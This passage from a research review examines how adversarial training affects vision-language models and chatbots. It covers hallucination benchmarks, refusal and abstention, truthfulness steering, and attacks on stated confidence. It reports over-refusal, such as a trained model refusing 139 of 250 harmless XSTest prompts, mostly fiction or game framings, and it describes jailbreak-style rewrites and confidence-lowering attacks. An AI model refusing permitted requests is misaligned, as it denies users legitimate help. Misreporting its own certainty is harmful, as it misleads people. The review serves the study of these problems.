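One possible explanation is that the attacks train the language model to rely less on the encoder's output and more on which objects usually appear together. This would help it reject a random absent object, which seldom fits the scene, but not an absent object that does fit, such as a mouse next to a laptop. The studies don't test this explanation directly.

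### Attacks on an ordinary encoder

The model that improved on POPE when attacks were added to tuning already had a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues applied the same training to LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its accuracy on clean questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. The training also gave no protection against the strong attack, under which both scores were zero. *Double Visual Defense* reports that a similar attempt produced a "completely crashed model".

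Malik and colleagues attribute the collapse to fragile visual features. They suggest that adversarial training then disrupts the link between the image and the language model.

The set-up makes this plausible. The encoder's weights stay fixed, so training the language model can't make the encoder's output more stable. An attacker can change that output almost at will, so during training it often has little to do with the picture. The language model may have to produce the correct caption, such as "a dog on a beach", from numbers that fit a kitchen. Its best option is to rely less on those numbers and produce captions that suit many pictures, which also makes it worse on unaltered ones. This is an extreme case of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

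If this explanation is right, the collapsed model should also mention many objects that aren't in the picture, because it would be describing typical scenes instead of the one shown. Measuring that model's POPE score would test this.

### Two encoders and bad weather

Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both CLIP and a robust encoder, AdvXL-H, and this combination did beat CLIP alone on POPE, with a mean F1 of 86.68 compared with 86.35. But it was nearly as easy to attack as CLIP. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, its average score on two captioning tests and a test of reading text in pictures was 8.1, compared with 6.7 for CLIP and 40.1 for AdvXL-H. An attacker needs to mislead only one of the two encoders. The small POPE gain might come from the robust features or from having a second encoder. Testing a pair of ordinary encoders would help to tell which.

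Fog and poor lighting also test ordinary performance, because nobody chooses them to make the model fail. The researchers applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity and measured how much the caption score fell from the mildest level to the most severe.

| Fall in caption score | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | Robustly pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
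| Motion blur | 22% | 61% | 47% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

The robustly pretrained encoder held up better than FARE on almost all of the 15 kinds of corruption, but ordinary CLIP did better than both on most of them. The robust encoder did better than CLIP on only five, including JPEG compression and two kinds of random noise, which change individual pixels much as attacks do.

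Adversarially trained encoders probably do poorly in fog because fog shrinks real differences to the size of the changes the encoders were trained to ignore. Suppose a grey car differs from the road behind it by 40 steps of brightness on a scale of 0 to 255. If fog reduces all contrast to a tenth, the difference is 4 steps. An encoder trained with a budget of 4/255 was trained to ignore changes of this size, so it may no longer distinguish the car from the road.

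Resistance to a deliberate attacker extends to accidental disturbances only if they stay within the limit set for the attacker, here 4 steps per pixel. Thick fog changes many pixels by far more than that.

### Seeing and knowing

A high POPE score is not evidence of knowledge about the world. A model could correctly report a flag in a picture of Australia's Parliament House and then wrongly place the building in Sydney. POPE would count the answer about the flag as correct but wouldn't test the one about the city. It also doesn't cover colours, numbers of objects or what people are doing, all of which a model can get wrong in a longer description.

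The robust models are also often much worse at reading text in pictures. In tests by Malik and colleagues on TextVQA, which measures this skill, LLaVA's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 42.9% with ordinary CLIP and 31.0% with FARE. With the robustly pretrained encoder it was 39.0%, which fell to 36.3% after tuning with attacks. Telling letters apart depends on fine detail, so a model that ignores small differences may misread a sign or a price and confidently report the wrong text.

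When developers replace only the encoder, as with FARE, the language model's weights don't change. It keeps the same stored facts, so any new error must come from the information it receives about the picture. A change in the POPE score is therefore not evidence about the model's factual knowledge in this case. Adversarial instruction tuning does change the language model and could affect stored facts, but it trains the model on answers about pictures.

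Some tests, such as OK-VQA, ask questions about pictures that require outside facts, like what an object is for. OK-VQA accuracy on unaltered pictures was 56.3% with ordinary CLIP, 53.8% with the robustly pretrained encoder and 52.7% after tuning with attacks. The sample was 500 pictures, so differences this small could be due to chance. On science questions with pictures, *Double Visual Defense* reports 69.6% for ordinary LLaVA and 67.0–68.0% for its robust versions. Both tests suggest a slight loss of accuracy, but neither shows whether a model failed to see something or lacked the relevant knowledge.

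A better test would ask the language model the same factual questions without any picture, before and after adversarial instruction tuning, and compare it with a copy tuned on unaltered pictures. The test would also be worth repeating on newer models. The POPE results all come from LLaVA-1.5, whose language model dates from 2023 and has only about 7 billion parameters. A stronger language model might make better use of a robust encoder.

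## Whether training to resist attacks teaches a model to admit ignorance

Most adversarial training of chatbots rewards refusing harmful requests. That reward doesn't depend on whether the model recognises what it knows, which it must do to admit ignorance. Practice at refusing might still lead a model to decline when it doesn't know an answer, instead of stating something false, but the evidence so far shows extra refusals that follow the wording or framing of a request.

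### Declining at random and declining when unsure

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 factual questions right and 300 wrong, and training then makes it decline 200 of the 1,000. It might decline at random, or mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong.

| Invented figures | Before training | Declines at random | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 560 | 650 |
| Wrong | 300 | 240 | 150 |
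| Declined | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct, as a share of answers given | 70% | 70% | 81% |
| Share of declined questions it would have got wrong | n/a | 30% | 75% |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −200 | −160 | 200 |

Declining at random and declining when the model doesn't know the answer both reduce false answers but also lose some correct ones. A count of wrong answers therefore makes random declining look like progress. So does a score with a three-point penalty for errors if the model's accuracy is below 75%, because such a model gains by answering less often. Accuracy on the questions the model answers exposes random declining, as long as researchers also report how many it answered. They can also check how the original model did on the declined questions. If it got them wrong no more often than the rest, the new model hasn't learned to recognise what it doesn't know.

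VeriFY, the self-checking method, made Gemma-2-9B abstain on more trivia questions. About four in five of these added abstentions replaced a wrong answer, although the original model got only 22% of the questions wrong. The same comparison for the 308 MMLU questions that R2D2 refused would show whether any of those refusals reflected ignorance.

### Excessive refusal

The usual test for excessive refusal is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. OR-Bench, a larger test, also includes 600 toxic prompts as a control. According to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, safety training is well balanced when a model accepts few toxic prompts and refuses few harmless ones.

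Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained Llama-3.1-8B against an attacker model that had to discover its own ways of rewriting harmful requests. Across five other kinds of attack, the harmful replies scored 43% lower on average for how specific and convincing they were. The trained model refused none of 100 everyday requests, but these came from the same collection as the harmless examples in its training. On XSTest, it refused 139 of the 250 harmless prompts and 99% of the unsafe ones.

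These refusals varied by type of prompt. The trained model answered 96% of the questions about public figures' privacy and 76% of the requests for definitions, but only 24% of the prompts with figurative language and 8% of those set in a safe context such as a game or story. The breakdown covers only the trained model, so it doesn't show how many of these prompts Llama refused before the training.

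The training set-up could explain the pattern. In the first stage every prompt was harmful, a refusal earned at least 0.55 and compliance earned nothing, so the model was never penalized for refusing. The attacker had often wrapped harmful requests in fiction or roleplay, and the defender apparently learned to treat those framings as warning signs. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the result on the grounds that most jailbreaks in circulation use such framings. That may be sensible for security, but whether a prompt is set in a story has no bearing on whether the model knows the answer. XSTest doesn't check facts, so an answer with an invented detail about a public figure would count as a good result.

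Developers can limit the extra refusals. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, train a model to refuse harmful requests under several perturbations of its activations. Under the same perturbations, a KL penalty keeps its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's. They report better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusal. Rewarding the model for finishing the user's task can also help, as PIPETTE's stable results on clean tasks suggest.

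A KL penalty doesn't teach abstention, because it also preserves the original model's guesses. The target-free study includes TruthfulQA but averages its score with scores from a science test and a mathematics test, which could hide a change in truthfulness.

### Unfamiliar names and harmful requests

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers investigated which internal features make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The model declined by default. A group of "can't answer" features was active when a user asked a question, and features for familiar names suppressed that group. The model could say which sport Michael Jordan played because it recognised the name, but it declined to answer about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers artificially activated the features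 for known names, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

One explanation of ordinary hallucinations is that a familiar name can switch off the default even when the requested fact is unfamiliar, so the model guesses.

The same study traced refusals of harmful requests to features that respond to dangerous content. Refusing a harmful request and admitting ignorance therefore seem to have different triggers, though they may share the later steps that produce "I can't". If adversarial training strengthens only the trigger for harm, the model will be no better at admitting ignorance. If it strengthens shared later steps, the model will decline more of everything, including questions it could answer. To get the results in the last column of the invented table, the model would have to recognise more accurately what it knows, and refusal targets don't reward that.

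Researchers could test whether adversarial training teaches a model to admit ignorance by asking it about famous, obscure and invented people before and after the training. If the model declined to answer more often for all three groups, that would suggest it had become more reluctant to answer in general.

### Truthfulness methods that weaken refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mechanisms from the opposite direction. They made models more truthful, then counted how often the models complied with harmful requests.

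The researchers first applied two existing methods to Llama-3-8B. Inference-time intervention (ITI) finds which attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) are linked to truthful answers and shifts their activity while the model writes. TruthX learns a "truthful" direction in the model's internal states and pushes those states along it. Both methods raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA but also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

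For a third test, the researchers trained a small add-on to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, then applied it in reverse at different strengths. AdvBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests.

| Steering of Llama-3-8B | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, StrongREJECT | Correct, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards false answers, strength 1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| None | 0.8% | 0.3% | 14.4% |
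| Away from false answers, strength 1 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Away, strength 2 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| Away, strength 3 | 27.9% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| Away, strength 5 | 74.8% | 66.5% | 26.1% |

Truthfulness improves greatly only when the steering is strong enough to also break down refusal. Steering this strongly in any direction might disrupt refusal, and the table doesn't include a random direction of equal strength for comparison. The published examples are also harmful requests with no jailbreak added, so the results are better evidence about ordinary refusal than about resistance to attackers.

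To find the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time and gave each a score:

score = (fall in log-probability of the wrong answer) − (fall in log-probability of the right answer)

Suppose disabling an attention head lowers the log-probability of "Sydney" by 0.8 and of "Canberra" by 0.1. The head scores 0.7, the difference, so it had been supporting the wrong answer. The researchers scored heads on harmful requests the same way, comparing a refusal with a harmful reply. Some heads supported both hallucination and refusal, and steering the model towards truthfulness weakened them. Disabling the top 20 of these shared heads made the model comply with many more harmful requests.

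That last test shows that refusal relies on the shared heads, but it didn't measure whether the model also hallucinated less. It also compared the altered model only with the intact one, not with a model missing 20 other heads. Some of the overlap may come from the test format. In both searches, the model had to choose between options A and B, so heads that handle this kind of choice could appear in both groups.

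The remedy protects refusal during fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into many separate features, identifies features in the shared heads that are specific to refusal. Each training step then drops the part of its update that lies along those features:

g⊥ = g − Π(g)

Here g is the gradient that fine-tuning would normally follow, and Π(g) is its part along the refusal features. If g is (3, 4) and refusal lies along the first axis, the update uses (0, 4).

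They tested the remedy while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on common-sense questions. In a harder version of the test, they added harmful requests paired with harmful replies, equal to 10% of the original data.

| Llama-3-8B | Average on ordinary tasks | Complied, AdvBench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 0.8% | 34.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning (LoRA) | 76.4% | 2.9% | 33.2% |
| With the remedy | 75.1% | 0.6% | 36.5% |
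| Standard, harmful examples added | 75.4% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| With the remedy, harmful examples added | 73.6% | 4.0% | 37.8% |

(The TruthfulQA scores here come from a multiple-choice version, so they don't match those in the steering table. The paper also claims a 19-point gain on ordinary tasks over another form of fine-tuning, but its own task scores average out to a gain of about 6.)

In these tests, the remedy clearly preserved refusal with little loss of task performance. But it wasn't tested with ITI or TruthX, so it's unknown whether it would make those methods safe.

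All of these experiments change a model's factuality and measure the effect on its safety. They are evidence that the two rely on shared components, but they don't measure how adversarial training affects factuality. Turning down a shared attention head may weaken refusal, yet training a model to refuse may not affect its factuality, since that training could strengthen other heads instead.

Studies also disagree about whether truthfulness and safety rise together. Jin and colleagues found that remedies for hallucination made vision-language models harder to jailbreak, and Gao and colleagues found neurons that increased both false answers and harmful compliance. Definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Mahmoud and colleagues count needlessly withholding information as a loss of truthfulness and define a hallucination as a false answer from a model that has the correct facts. Under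 these definitions, a change that makes a model share more of what it knows could raise both its truthfulness and its harmful compliance. These tests don't measure whether a model admits ignorance, which is a different skill.

### ARREST

Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *ARREST*, argue that falsehoods and unsafe replies both arise when a model's internal states drift away from the desired ones. They cite findings that models represent known and unknown entities differently. Their method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains a small external network to correct its states:

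1. Simple classifiers identify the layer where desired and undesired states differ most.
2. A generator network turns the state at that layer into a corrected one. For facts, the target is the model's own state when its prompt includes the correct answer. For safety, it is the state of a chat version of the model that has had safety training.
3. A discriminator network learns to distinguish corrected states from target states, and the generator learns to fool it.
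4. When the model answers a question, the corrected state replaces the original.

"Adversarial" refers to the contest in step 3. Nobody crafts inputs to make the language model fail, so this isn't adversarial training in the security sense. The generator minimises

log(1 − D(G(h))) + λ‖G(h) − ĥ‖²

where h is the original state, G(h) the corrected one and ĥ the target. D is the discriminator's estimate that a state is a real target. The first term rewards fooling the discriminator, and the second rewards closeness to the target.

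The table compares ARREST with the best of five methods that have no such contest.

| Factual accuracy | Original | Best other method | ARREST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 13.8% | 45.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 12.6% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 21.0% | 27.8% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 10.1% | 44.2% | 49.2% |
| Vicuna-7B, TruthfulQA | 24.1% | 34.6% | 40.4% |
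| Vicuna-7B, TriviaQA | 15.0% | 29.3% | 35.6% |

Most of the improvement over the original models is therefore possible without adversarial training. The original models' scores also look too low to reflect knowledge alone. Altinisik and colleagues measured 79.9% on trivia questions for Llama-3.1-8B, though with a different set-up. Dasgupta and colleagues count a reply as factual if it is similar enough to a reference answer, so some of the gain may come from shorter, clearer answers. A network trained on reading-comprehension questions scored higher on TruthfulQA (50.3%) than the one trained on TruthfulQA, which may reflect a general change in how the model answers. An "I don't know" would usually fail the similarity test, so the scores don't measure abstention.

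The ablations, tests that change parts of a method to see which ones matter, vary only λ and the number of corrected layers. Raising λ above 10⁻⁷ made the results worse, which suggests that the discriminator contributes something. But none of the ablations removes the discriminator, so they don't show what share of the gains comes from adversarial training. Measuring that share would require training a generator on the second term alone.

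ARREST is also weaker evidence for a common cause than its name suggests, because it uses separate networks for facts and safety. The published tests run the factual networks on factual questions and the safety networks on harmful requests. They show that one design can serve both purposes, but a single correction that fixed both problems would be much stronger evidence that they share a mechanism.

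### Confidence under attack

A model can also admit ignorance by giving an answer with low confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, then searched for small changes to the question that lowered that confidence. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5.

One attack, which replaced, swapped or deleted words, lowered the stated confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 points where it worked. It also changed 42% of the correct answers and 74% of the wrong ones. This difference is consistent with the models having guessed when they were wrong, although deleting words can sometimes change what a question means. Another attack added a string of optimised words to the system prompt, which lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 10.3 points, compared with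 0.3 points for random words about uncertainty.

The cases where confidence barely changed are more worrying. Attacks aimed only at the answer reduced accuracy but lowered confidence by at most 5%, so the models made more mistakes while sounding almost as sure. Obadinma and Zhu also removed words from questions one by one, most important first. Even with most of a question gone, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level. A model can't know the answer to a question that is mostly missing, so its stated confidence can't reliably show when it doesn't know.

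One study tested defences that paraphrase the prompt, make random changes to it or filter out suspicious text. These gave little protection, and the first two often changed the model's stated confidence on prompts that nobody had attacked. The study didn't include adversarial training, and there is little direct evidence on how such training affects a chatbot's calibration.

Refusal targets don't reward a model for choosing better which questions to decline or for stating its confidence more accurately. Suppose the model in the invented example always states 90% confidence. It overstates its accuracy by 20 percentage points before training, and by the same amount after it learns to decline at random. If it declines when unsure, the gap shrinks to about 9 points, because more of its remaining answers are right.

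Developers could instead train a model to give the same confidence however an attacker words the question. The reward would also have to depend on how well that confidence matches the share of answers that are right, because a model that outputs "90%" every time would be perfectly consistent.
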